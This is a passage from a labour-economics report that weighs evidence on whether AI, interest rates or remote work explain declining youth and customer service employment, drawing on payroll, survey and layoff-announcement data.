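Three details weaken the conclusion that monetary policy explains the drop in postings. When Lodefalk and colleagues used the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, which the US payroll study also uses, more of the fall came after ChatGPT's release. They also found that exposed occupations were no more sensitive to monetary policy than others, so it is unclear why a rate rise should have hit them harder. And the comparison period was mostly the pandemic, so the 12 percent fall may partly reflect a return to normal. After ChatGPT's release, postings for exposed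 occupations fell a further 21 percent among jobs that people cannot do from home, but did not fall further among jobs that they can, which probably include most call-centre work.

The employment results are quite different. Lodefalk and colleagues used monthly government records for the whole Swedish workforce to compare workers of the same age at the same employer whose jobs were more and less exposed to AI. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was only 1 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. But the gap grew quickly from 2024 and reached 5.5 percent in the first half of 2025. The gap was 4.9 percent for workers aged 26 to 30, while employment of workers over 50 in exposed jobs rose 1.3 percent.

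Lodefalk and colleagues also ran a placebo test with the start date set to July 2022, after the rate rise but before ChatGPT. The gap stayed flat through 2023 and then widened sharply. If the rate rise had caused it, the widening should have begun earlier. However, the two groups had not moved perfectly in parallel before 2022, and Sweden's employment protection law favours longer-serving staff when companies cut jobs, which could also produce an age gap. Lodefalk and colleagues do not know which employers used AI, and they note that researchers using the same employer-level method in Finland found no effect on young workers.

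The two Swedish results are compatible if employers advertised about as many AI-exposed jobs after ChatGPT as before but filled more of them with experienced people. Some advocates of the AI explanation expect this shift, which would change the mix of customer service workers far more than their number.

### The payroll study of young workers

The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is the best-known evidence that AI is already reducing jobs. Its latest version, from August 2026, follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at companies that used the payroll processor ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. Its main finding is a 19 percent gap between 22- to 25-year-olds in more exposed jobs and those in less exposed jobs.

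Customer service makes up a large part of this result, as the second-largest occupation in the most exposed fifth. Help-desk work is the eleventh-largest. The largest is chief executives, which suggests that the sample's job codes are rough. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, shows that employment of customer service representatives has fallen since November 2022 among those aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, and has grown in every older group.

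The gap between the most and least exposed jobs comes from hiring. Since 2022 the rate at which young workers leave their employers has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Hiring rates for the two groups of jobs diverged after 2022, later than the gap in US job postings appeared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also followed a smaller set of companies back to 2018, comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed. Young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020. They had lost that gain by November 2022, and roughly another 17 points by June 2026.

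The end of the hiring boom does not easily explain those last 17 points, but the decline continued at nearly the same speed after ChatGPT arrived. The gap moved by about 5 points a year before November 2022 and slightly less than that afterwards. AI may have started to drive the decline just as the correction after the boom ended, but the overall trend does not require that explanation.

The gap's recent growth is harder to explain by a cause that predates the AI tools. Workers leave the 22 to 25 age group quickly, by turning 26 or by quitting, so the effect of a single hiring cut soon levels off. Suppose half the group leaves each year, and employers cut hiring in exposed jobs once, by 20 percent, in the spring of 2022. The gap would have reached about 18 percent by July 2025 and grown by only one more point by June 2026. The measured gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and grew by four points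 in those eleven months, so the pressure on hiring was probably still increasing.

In a comparison across the whole economy, a bad year at certain companies can look like an effect of AI. Comparing workers inside the same company helps avoid this mistake. Suppose a software company employs 90 young people in jobs exposed to AI and 10 in other jobs, while a hospital employs 10 and 90. The software company loses customers and cuts both groups by 20 percent, while the hospital grows both by 10 percent. Across the two employers, exposed jobs fall by 17 percent and other jobs rise by 7 percent, even though each employer changed both groups at the same rate.

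| | Exposed jobs, before | Exposed jobs, after | Other jobs, before | Other jobs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| Hospital | 10 | 11 | 90 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 83 | 100 | 107 |

Exposed jobs have fallen 22 percent relative to the others (83 ÷ 107 = 0.78), yet neither company treated its exposed workers differently. To avoid this mistake, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate an equation with a separate term for every company in every month:

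log of expected employment = (company and exposure group) + (company and month) + (exposure group and month)

The company-and-month term is the same for everyone at a company in a given month, so it accounts for the software company's 20 percent cut and the hospital's 10 percent growth. The company-and-group term accounts for some companies always employing more of one kind of worker. Only the last term, which measures whether exposed groups shrank relative to their colleagues, is used to estimate the effect of AI, and in the example it is zero. However, a hiring freeze that affects call agents more than their colleagues would still look like an effect of AI.

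Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, with this control, the decline among young workers in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024 and had reached about 16 percent by October 2025. The 2024 date fits an AI explanation better than the timing of the raw trend does. It comes about a year after the first business AI products and matches the Swedish employment data.

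The 16 percent figure has not held up. In the August 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the matching of job codes and filled in missing ones, since ADP has no job title for about 30 percent of workers. The estimated decline within companies up to June 2026 is now 7 percent for the most exposed fifth and 11 percent for the next fifth, relative to the least exposed. Under the first version's stricter rules, which keep only larger employers, the decline is 5 percent for the most exposed fifth, which could be due to chance, and 12 percent for the next fifth, which remains statistically significant.

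The revision weakened the evidence for the most exposed fifth of jobs, which includes customer service and help-desk work. The 2024 starting date also deserves less confidence than it had in February, because it comes from the data before the revision. The gap within companies is now much smaller than the raw gap of 19 percent. The two figures compare slightly different groups, but the difference between them suggests that a good part of the raw gap reflects which companies hired and which did not.

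A decline caused by AI should be largest where employers use it most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked US states by how much their residents use Claude relative to the size of the labour force. Among young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest use and by much less in those with the lowest. But states that use Claude heavily probably also have more technology companies, which had other reasons to stop hiring.

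Researchers with data on individual companies disagree about whether adopting AI reduced employment among young workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reviews a US study in which junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted generative AI compared with those that did not. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but it was unrelated to whether their employers encouraged the use of AI. If AI were doing these workers' jobs, companies that encouraged its use should have hired fewer of them than other companies did.

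The ADP companies may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the increase could be due to chance. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial companies, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Revised population estimates in the Census data may account for a small part of the difference.

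### The same test for customer service

Most of these studies combine customer service with software development, accounting and many other occupations. Considered separately, customer service employment seems to have started declining later. If employers had cut replacement hiring by 45 percent in April 2022, as the manager in the example did, the number of representatives would have been about 5 percent lower a year later. But the household survey shows 3 percent more full-time representatives in 2023 than in 2022.

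Most of the losses in service and help-desk jobs came after the first support products built on large language models went on sale in the summer of 2023, so the argument that jobs exposed to AI declined before ChatGPT is weak for this occupation. The exception is the early losses at contract call centres and big stores, which came before those products were on sale.

The decline's late start does not prove that AI caused it. In the household survey, almost the whole fall came between 2023 and 2024, when few companies had the tools. The losses stopped as more companies got them, which is the reverse of what the AI explanation predicts. A 10 percent fall in one year is also too fast to result from employers cautiously leaving some vacancies unfilled. Only about 11 percent of representatives leave the occupation in a year, so employers would have had to stop hiring almost completely or dismiss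 people as well. Some of the drop is probably sampling noise.

Interest rates fit the start of the fall better, given the delay that Zens and colleagues estimated, but they fit the aftermath less well. The Federal Reserve had cut its rate by 1.75 percentage points by December 2025, but the household survey shows no recovery that year. Rates were still far above their 2021 level, however.

Employment of the youngest representatives was still well below its 2022 level in mid-2026, while employers in the ADP sample had added older ones. A tool that reduces the need for beginners explains this difference more easily than a one-off budget cut or a shortage of workers in 2022. Based on timing alone, AI explains who gets hired in customer service more convincingly than it explains the fall in total employment.

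The official count for May 2026, due in spring 2027, should help show when the decline happened. If BLS keeps its usual schedule, the count will use only survey answers from November 2023 onward, all collected after support chatbots went on sale. It will probably fall whatever employers did in 2025 and 2026, because the older answers that still raise the May 2025 figure will drop out. If the number of representatives fell 10 percent around the end of 2023 and then held steady, the published count would still drop 3 to 4 percent, so only a clearly larger drop would show that employers were still cutting jobs.

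## Whether jobs more exposed to AI shrank more than similar jobs

Much besides AI changed after 2022, so the timing of job cuts alone can't show whether AI caused them. Most researchers instead compare occupations with different exposure to AI over the same months. Higher interest rates, inflation and weak spending don't distort this comparison if they affected every occupation equally.

Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs doesn't remove the effect of a shock that hits only office work. If employers cut 4 percent of their desk staff because they had over-hired in 2021, and builders hired as usual, a 4-point gap would appear even without AI. This risk is considerable because exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) ranked US occupations by how much AI's ability to do the work has grown. In the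 top quarter, 63 percent of workers have a bachelor's degree and inflation-adjusted pay is about $46 an hour, compared with 11 percent and $21 in the bottom quarter. When the pandemic hit in spring 2020, unemployment rose by about 5 percentage points in the top quarter and 16 in the bottom.

### An exposure score that follows the technology

Most exposure scores describe AI at a single date, but Dominski and colleagues scored every occupation at four stages of the technology: software that predates generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and agents (which carry out whole tasks). They split 19,281 work tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, into 99,157 smaller steps. Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated each step at each stage.

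Each task has three percentage ratings. A is the share of working time AI could save. B is the share of the task AI could complete to a professional standard without a person. C is the share on which people keep an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment.

exposure = (A + B + (100 − C)) ÷ 3

Suppose AI could save 60 percent of the time a representative spends explaining a bill and could complete 45 percent of the task alone, while people keep an advantage on 30 percent of it. The task scores (60 + 45 + (100 − 30)) ÷ 3, or about 58. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with more weight on tasks that more of its workers report doing.

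The average occupation's exposure score rose from 12 before generative AI to 45 at the agent stage. The score rose by 50 points for customer service representatives, 49 for help-desk workers, 57 for software developers and 11 for housekeepers. Dominski and colleagues use the rise rather than the level because the level partly reflects how digital a job was before generative AI. The rise also correlates more strongly with the share of workers who say they use AI (0.71, compared with 0.57 for the level at the agent stage).

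### The regression, term by term

The employment figures come from the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Dominski and colleagues compared each of the first two quarters of 2026 with the same quarter of 2023, in about 450 occupations:

change in log employment = β × (rise in exposure) + γ × (make-up of the workforce) + (quarter effect) + error

The left side is close to the percentage change in the number of people doing the job over three years. The rise in exposure is measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation is about 12 points, roughly the gap between the average office support job and the average computer job, so β is the extra change in employment that goes with an extra 12 points of exposure.

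The regression controls for the make-up of each occupation's workforce using twelve shares from 2023, covering age, sex, race, education and region, so β compares occupations that employed similar people. The quarter effect accounts for changes that affected every occupation equally. The error contains everything else. If a shock unrelated to AI was correlated with exposure, β would wrongly include its effect. Dominski and colleagues don't claim that β is the causal effect of AI.

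They also ran the regression as a placebo test on three-year periods that began in late 2018 or 2019 and ended before ChatGPT's release.

| Workers | β, 2023 to 2026 | β, placebo years |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.89 (1.45) | 0.49 (1.25) |
| Under 30 | −8.20 (1.92) | −0.70 (2.06) |
| Under 30, no bachelor's degree | −9.80 (2.58) | −1.34 (2.27) |
| Under 30, bachelor's degree | −2.87 (3.46) | −1.39 (3.13) |

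The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages when small. The number in brackets is the standard error, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

Total employment did not fall detectably more in the exposed occupations, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of exposure. People under 30 are about a quarter of the workforce, so that loss would cut the total by about 2 percent, which matches the estimate in the first row. The estimates for workers aged 30 to 49 and 50 to 64 are both close to zero.

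The occupations more exposed to AI did not shrink much, but their workers became older and better educated. The clearest fall was among young people without a degree, who fill most entry-level customer service jobs, although most public worry has been about new graduates. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 rose by 4.49 log points per standard deviation of AI exposure.

The flat placebo makes it unlikely that exposed jobs were steadily losing young workers before ChatGPT, but it can't show what happens to them after an ordinary downturn. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Meng and Chen compared the recent decline with the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, and found similar relative declines among young workers. In those recessions, employment in exposed jobs also fell among older workers, whereas the recent estimate for older workers is slightly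 positive, though imprecise.

### Which occupations lost young workers

β is an average over occupations, so Dominski and colleagues could calculate how much each occupation contributes to it. They first removed the part of each change that the workforce shares predict. An occupation then pulls β down if its exposure rose more than predicted while its young workforce shrank, or if its exposure rose less than predicted while its young workforce grew.

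Suppose there are only two occupations of equal size, call agents and nurses. Call agents' exposure rose by one standard deviation more than predicted, and their young workforce shrank by 12 percent relative to the prediction. Nurses' exposure rose by one standard deviation less than predicted, and their young workforce grew by 6 percent more than predicted. The regression coefficient β is (1 × −12 + −1 × 6) ÷ (1² + 1²) = −9. Call agents contribute −6 and nurses −3, so a third of the "decline in exposed jobs" comes from an occupation whose young workforce grew.

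In the real data, customer service representatives account for about a quarter of the −8.20 estimate. Office and administrative support accounts for 42 percent, although it employs only 13 percent of young workers. Computer occupations had the largest rise in exposure but account for only 2 percent. About two-fifths of the estimate comes from groups whose exposure rose less than average, such as health care and food service, where the number of young workers held steady or grew. Some of the apparent damage to exposed jobs may therefore reflect hospital job growth that has other causes.

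The number of representatives under 30 fell by about 23 percent in three years, from 946,000 in the first half of 2023, a drop of more than 200,000. In the same survey, the number of full-time representatives of all ages fell by 229,000 between 2023 and 2025. The two figures cover different dates and groups of workers, but young people probably account for most of the decline in the occupation.

Without the workforce controls, exposure alone predicts that a job whose exposure rose by 50 points would have lost about 14 percent of its young workers, less than customer service lost. The extra loss may come from something specific to customer service, such as offshoring, or from AI tools that suit this work better than the exposure score reflects.

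Help-desk workers are a useful comparison because their exposure to AI rose almost as much as representatives' did. Among young workers without a degree, the number of representatives fell by about 22 percent and the number of help-desk workers by about 13 percent. The help-desk figure is rough because the survey found only about 61,000 such workers in 2023, but a similar rise in exposure clearly didn't lead to equal losses.

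### Fewer hires rather than layoffs

If employers had been dismissing young workers from jobs exposed to AI, unemployment among those workers should have risen. Dominski and colleagues found a change of −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.30. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so it doesn't count someone a call centre never hired as an unemployed representative. A fall in employment with no rise in unemployment therefore points to fewer hires.

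Dominski and colleagues checked this by linking consecutive monthly interviews with the same people. For each standard deviation of exposure, the number of young people without a degree entering an occupation each month fell by 1.45 for every 100 workers already there. Most of the missing entrants would have come from unemployment or outside the labour force. The number leaving did not rise. Few people in the survey change jobs in any month, so they treat these estimates as less precise than the main ones.

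*Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve note by Atkinson and Yamco (2026), also found that fewer people were moving straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, and that layoffs were not the main reason for the decline. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise attributed the gap it found to hiring.

Graduates are an exception. Their unemployment rate rose by about half a percentage point per standard deviation of AI exposure, although the number of employed graduates in these occupations did not fall. Some graduates must have lost or left jobs while employers hired others.

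The change in who holds these jobs also affects pay figures. Average hourly pay rose by 1.94 log points per standard deviation, but Dominski and colleagues found no increase when they compared workers with the same age, education and other characteristics. They conclude that average pay rose because the workforce had changed. This could explain some of the rise in representatives' median wage, which a shortage of workers might also explain. But it would probably account for a rise of only about 3 percent, while representatives' pay rose 9 percentage points more than the overall median.

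### How firm the 8 percent is

The estimate depends heavily on the first half of 2026. For workers under 30, the three-year comparison ending in the last quarter of 2025 gives a fall of 3.18 log points, which could be due to chance. The comparison ending one quarter later gives a fall of 8.16 log points. A regression by Dominski and colleagues that uses every quarter since early 2023, and the exposure score current at the time, gives a fall of about 5 log points. The jump in 2026 coincides with the spread of AI agents at work, but two quarters are too few to distinguish an effect of agents from other changes or noise in the survey.

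The result holds up better in checks for a shock to office work. In one, Dominski and colleagues compared each occupation only with others in the same broad group, such as representatives with other office clerks, which removes the effect of any shock that hit all office work equally. The fall among young workers was still 9.72 log points, though with a larger standard error of 3.27. Controlling for the mix of industries reduced the estimate to 6.57. It was 8.45 when they excluded computer occupations, where the technology industry's contraction would show most.

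The exposure score may also reflect hindsight, because language models produced it in 2026 and might have rated customer service as exposed after reading that the jobs were disappearing. Dominski and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two scores other researchers had published in 2023, one of them from *GPTs are GPTs*. The falls were slightly larger, at 10.30 and 9.24 log points.

All these scores are based on task lists that change slowly, while employers change jobs all the time. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) instead measured the exposure of individual US job advertisements. Average exposure fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, about half of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and almost two-fifths came from changes in the tasks within similar jobs.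 A representative in 2026 may therefore do less of the work that gave the occupation its high score.

### The remote-work explanation

Remote work spread through many of the same occupations as AI a few years earlier. Beginners learn partly by working alongside experienced colleagues, which is harder when everyone works from home. An employer with a remote team may therefore prefer to hire someone who already knows the job. Employers would then hire fewer young people for office jobs even if AI had no effect.

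*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) reports that the unemployment rate of college graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, while that of older graduates fell from 1.9 to 1.8 percent. The rise was concentrated in jobs that people can do from home. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of the increase for young graduates up to 2024, though they call the calculation back-of-the-envelope.

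Their evidence on the mechanism comes from a single Fortune 500 company. Employees who sat near their teammates got more feedback, and the youngest benefited most. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and resumed hiring them after reopening, except on teams spread across several locations. This is good evidence that distance affected the company's hiring, but training a call agent takes weeks, so less may be lost by doing it remotely.

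*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tests AI exposure and remote work against each other as explanations for the decline in hiring of beginners. It uses records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Occupations more exposed to AI also tend to rank higher on remote work (rank correlation 0.77), so a study that measured only AI exposure would find a decline in exposed jobs even if employers had stopped hiring beginners only because of remote work.

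Lambert and Schindler first tested the two measures separately. In comparisons within companies, the junior share of new hires fell by 1.88 percentage points for each standard deviation of remote-work exposure and by 1.59 points for each standard deviation of AI exposure. When they put both measures in the same regression, the remote-work estimate was still 1.57 points, but the AI estimate shrank to 0.45. Companies that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar companies that hadn't.

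The results don't rule out a large effect of AI on customer service. Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of hiring, which wouldn't change if a company cut junior and senior hiring by the same proportion. They had no comparable measure of actual AI adoption. Their hiring records come mainly from LinkedIn profiles, and although they weighted the data to correct for this, call-centre workers without degrees probably appear less often than analysts and engineers.

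Dominski and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their own estimate for workers under 30:

| Held constant | β, workers under 30 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about remote work | −8.20 (1.92) |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −8.42 (2.23) |
| Change in the share working remotely since 2023 | −7.60 (1.99) |
| Share working remotely in 2023 | −5.67 (2.69) |
| Share in 2023 and change since | −4.70 (2.79) |
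| Share of hours worked remotely in 2023 and change since | −4.42 (2.71) |

Remote work therefore accounts for anywhere from almost none to nearly half of the decline. The remaining decline is less certain, because the last two estimates are less than twice their standard errors. Part of that uncertainty is unavoidable, because remote jobs and exposed jobs are mostly the same, so holding one constant leaves little variation in the other.

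Researchers disagree about how much AI matters once remote work is taken into account. In a working paper described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found no consistent harm to new workers in AI-exposed occupations. But according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the gap in the payroll study remains after controlling for remote work. In the Swedish job ads, the additional fall after ChatGPT's release came in jobs that people cannot do from home, the opposite of what would be expected if remote work were the cause.

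Remote work also fits the timing of customer service job losses poorly. It surged in 2020, yet the number of full-time representatives rose by 16 percent between 2021 and 2023. Lambert and Schindler suggest that employers changed their hiring only once emergency arrangements had become permanent, in 2022 and 2023. That is possible, but then remote work, like high interest rates, could explain the losses only if its effect was delayed.

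### Companies that use AI and companies that don't

Researchers can avoid relying on exposure scores by comparing employers who use AI with employers who don't. Two workplaces can employ the same kinds of people, face the same economy and differ only in whether they adopted the tools.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations that include customer support and IT support. It links their answers to national records of everyone's jobs, hours and pay up to December 2024. About 43 percent of the employers encouraged their staff to use AI chatbots, and 6 percent banned them. Size, age and productivity explained very little of the difference in policy between employers in the same occupation, which makes it fairer to compare employers that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't.

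Young workers in exposed occupations fared worse in Denmark too, but the gap was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Employment, hiring, departures and the wage bill moved in parallel at the two groups of workplaces, even where the employer also supplied a chatbot and training. For earnings and hours, Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The results held across occupations. The 11 occupations consistently made up about 20 percent of all hours worked in Denmark, so they didn't shrink as a group.

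Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, so strict job protection doesn't explain the absence of an effect. However, the study could still miss job losses in customer service for three reasons. The survey asked about chatbots that workers use in their own jobs, so a company whose bot answers customers directly might not count as an adopter, although such bots could save the most labour. The sample also starts from people who still had these jobs in June 2024, so it leaves out workplaces that had closed their support desks by then. And if all employers had cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work, adopters and non-adopters would look the same.

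By the end of 2024, Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely than similar non-users to have moved into a new occupation, and the link was clearest for people who moved into IT support. Chatbots may help newcomers do work that once took more experience, or newcomers may find chatbots more useful than experienced workers do. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such pattern in customer support, and suggest this is because newcomers there have to work within their employer's established systems.

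The other Nordic evidence is mixed. Dominski and colleagues cite three 2026 papers based on national records, one from Finland and two from Norway, that found little effect on young workers. But in the Swedish records, young workers in exposed jobs had clearly fallen behind by 2025.

American studies comparing AI adopters with other firms must rely on indirect evidence of adoption. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, counts a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for people to build AI into its operations. Headcount grew 27 percent more at adopters than at other firms. The difference was 31 percent for senior staff but only 6 percent for junior staff.

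This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because the adopters were already growing faster. If their junior headcount had been on course to grow 15 percent more than at other firms, for example, the 6 percent would be a slowdown. This may be why an earlier study that identified adopters in the same way reported a fall in junior employment at these firms. The definition also misses much of the AI use in customer service, because a retailer that buys a ready-made support bot need not advertise for AI specialists and would then count as a non-adopter.

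### How much job loss a finding of no effect can hide

Most studies comparing exposed and unexposed occupations for workers of all ages have found no clear fall in employment. This does not prove that AI had no effect, because the estimates may be too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large an effect could go undetected.

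Meng and Chen start from surveys of how Americans use their working time. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, workers aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their hours using generative AI and said it saved them between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of their hours, or roughly 0.36 of an hour for each hour of use. If employers turned all of the saved time into job cuts, an occupation whose workers spend 10 percent of their time with AI would have about 3.6 percent fewer jobs.

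Next, they re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, and found that its margin of error allows a response of up to 0.39 per unit of AI time, or a job loss of about 3.9 percent in the same occupation. If employers had converted every saved hour into job cuts, the loss would have been 3.6 percent, so the data can't rule that out. A second comparison, by the economist Bharat Chandar, allows a response of up to 0.45, against 0.35 under full conversion. At average levels of AI use, full conversion would have removed only about 2 percent of jobs, which is easy to miss in a household survey.

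Meng and Chen also used the employer survey that counts customer service representatives, tracking 686 occupations from May 2022 to May 2025. Among occupations in the same broad group, employment fell by 0.7 percent more for each additional standard deviation of AI exposure, but the standard error was about 0.8, too large to rule out no effect. When they compared occupations across all groups, the difference was a clear 2.7 percent. The same comparison for 2016 to 2019 showed a difference of 1.6 percent, so some of the later decline may continue an older trend in office work.

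These calculations assume that jobs in every occupation respond equally to each hour of AI use, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. The calculations show that the existing null results are compatible with substantial displacement, but not that this displacement happened.

For time savings alone to cut customer service jobs by 10 percent, representatives would have to spend about 28 percent of their hours using AI, four to seven times the average, and employers would have to turn every saved hour into job cuts. Bots that answer customers directly could cut jobs even if workers used AI much less. The time-use surveys don't capture the work these bots do because they count only the hours that workers themselves spend with AI.

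## What employers say about why they cut

Employers know why they closed a call centre or stopped hiring for it, and many large ones state their reasons publicly. Researchers with payroll records have to infer the reasons. An AI-attributed cut is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. Most news stories about such cuts rely on a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff find new jobs.

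### How Challenger counts job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce, using notices of large layoffs that companies file with state labour departments, and sorts them by industry, state and stated reason. Its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 28 reasons for the 1,206,374 cuts announced in 2025. The figures for the 28 reasons add up exactly to the total, so Challenger counts each cut under one reason, even if a company blames both AI and weak sales.

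Some of the reasons, such as "restructuring" (133,611 cuts) and "cost-cutting" (81,392), describe what a company did rather than why, and employers gave no reason for 21,918 cuts. Challenger attributed 54,836 cuts to AI and another 20,219 to a "technological update" that might have involved AI, so the AI total for 2025 could be anywhere from about 55,000 to 75,000. None of the 28 headings covers a shortage of workers, so the count can't be used to test that explanation.

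CME Group (2026), a financial exchange operator, advises caution in reading Challenger's count of announced job cuts. An announced cut may be a layoff, a retirement that the company won't replace, or a vacancy that nobody had filled. It may take effect at once or over months, and it may never happen if business improves. Challenger doesn't count jobs that companies remove in small batches over a long period, so it misses most attrition.

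The count also covers only a small part of all layoffs, because most dismissals happen at companies that make no announcement. US employers laid off or discharged about 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025, according to the BLS, while announced cuts averaged about 100,000 a month.

Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026), a post on an economics blog, uses a Granger causality test to check whether past layoff announcements help to predict later layoffs. Leaving out the pandemic, Challenger's quarterly totals of announced cuts did help to predict the layoffs that BLS measures. The post therefore forecast that layoffs would rise going into 2026. The test uses only the number of cuts, so it can't show whether employers' stated reasons are true.

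### The 2026 figures

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October, according to Challenger's own summary, *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). *AI job cuts near 21,000* (2026), an article in the trade publication Human Resources Director, reports that employers cited AI for 20,992 of the cuts and market and economic conditions for 25,107. Economic conditions had been the most common reason for three months in a row.

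From January to November, employers cited AI for 142,393 of 692,510 announced cuts, or 21 percent. In the same months of 2025, they cited it for 54,694 of 1,170,821, or 5 percent. Part of the increase in share is because mass layoffs in the federal government made the 2025 total unusually high. Outside government, announced cuts fell by about 22 percent, compared with 41 percent overall. But the number of cuts attributed to AI still rose by 160 percent.

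The figures vary widely from month to month. The table's 2025 figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025), its *Challenger Report* (2025) for November, and the December report. The May 2026 figures come from a second CME Group note (2026).

| Month | Announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 31,039 | 20% |
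| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 35,553 | 142 | 0.4% |
| April 2026 | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The 30-fold change in the count over five months reflects when a few very large companies published their plans, not an equally large change in what software can do. Technology companies, for example, announced 38,242 cuts in May, two-fifths of that month's total.

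In November 2026, consumer products companies announced 16,807 job cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Procter & Gamble had said that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. Announced cuts in Ohio, the company's home state, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. If Challenger attributed most of these cuts to AI, this one company's plan accounts for more than half of the month's AI total. Few of those jobs would be in customer service, because product supply means factories and distribution.

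Insurers, which employ many customer service representatives, announced 5,711 job cuts in November, according to Challenger. This was their highest monthly total on record, slightly above that of November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Challenger sorts cuts by industry, not occupation, so its figures don't show how many were customer service jobs.

In the same week, Horsley and Martin (2026), in *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added*, reported that new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to their lowest level in decades. Employers can announce cuts while claims fall because a plan that runs to 2030 need not put anyone on benefits in 2026, and early retirement doesn't either.

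### How much of the customer service decline the count could cover

Challenger began tracking AI as a reason for job cuts in 2023. By the end of 2025, employers had attributed 71,825 cuts to it across all occupations. Customer service lost 284,090 jobs between May 2022 and May 2025. Even if all the cuts attributed to AI had been customer service jobs lost by May 2025, they would account for about a quarter of that loss. By the end of 2024, employers had attributed 16,989 cuts to AI, equal to 6 percent of the customer service loss.

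Announced AI layoffs are too few to explain the decline up to 2025, whether or not employers are honest about their reasons. The 142,393 cuts of 2026 came after the latest official headcount, so they can't explain the decline it shows. AI could still have caused much of that decline through attrition.

Even when an employer sincerely attributes job cuts to AI, software may not be doing the work. After the April figures, Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that AI was taking the money for the jobs, whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves. For example, a company might dismiss 100 support agents who cost $52,000 a year each and spend the $5.2 million on AI computing for a different department. It could truthfully say that it cut the jobs because of AI, but no bot would be answering customers, so they would wait longer or the remaining agents would work harder.

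Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data company Lightcast, doubts that employers are replacing workers on a large scale. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), she says that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Her remark is about the whole economy, where even a 10 percent fall in customer service employment would barely show in the data.

### What customer service managers report

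Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveys the people who run customer service departments, so it does not have to infer occupations from industries. Their answers are also not publicly announced under their company's name. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21 percent of the 275 managers in the latest survey, conducted in July and August 2026, said they had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. These managers cut an average of 16.7 percent of their workforce over 18 months.

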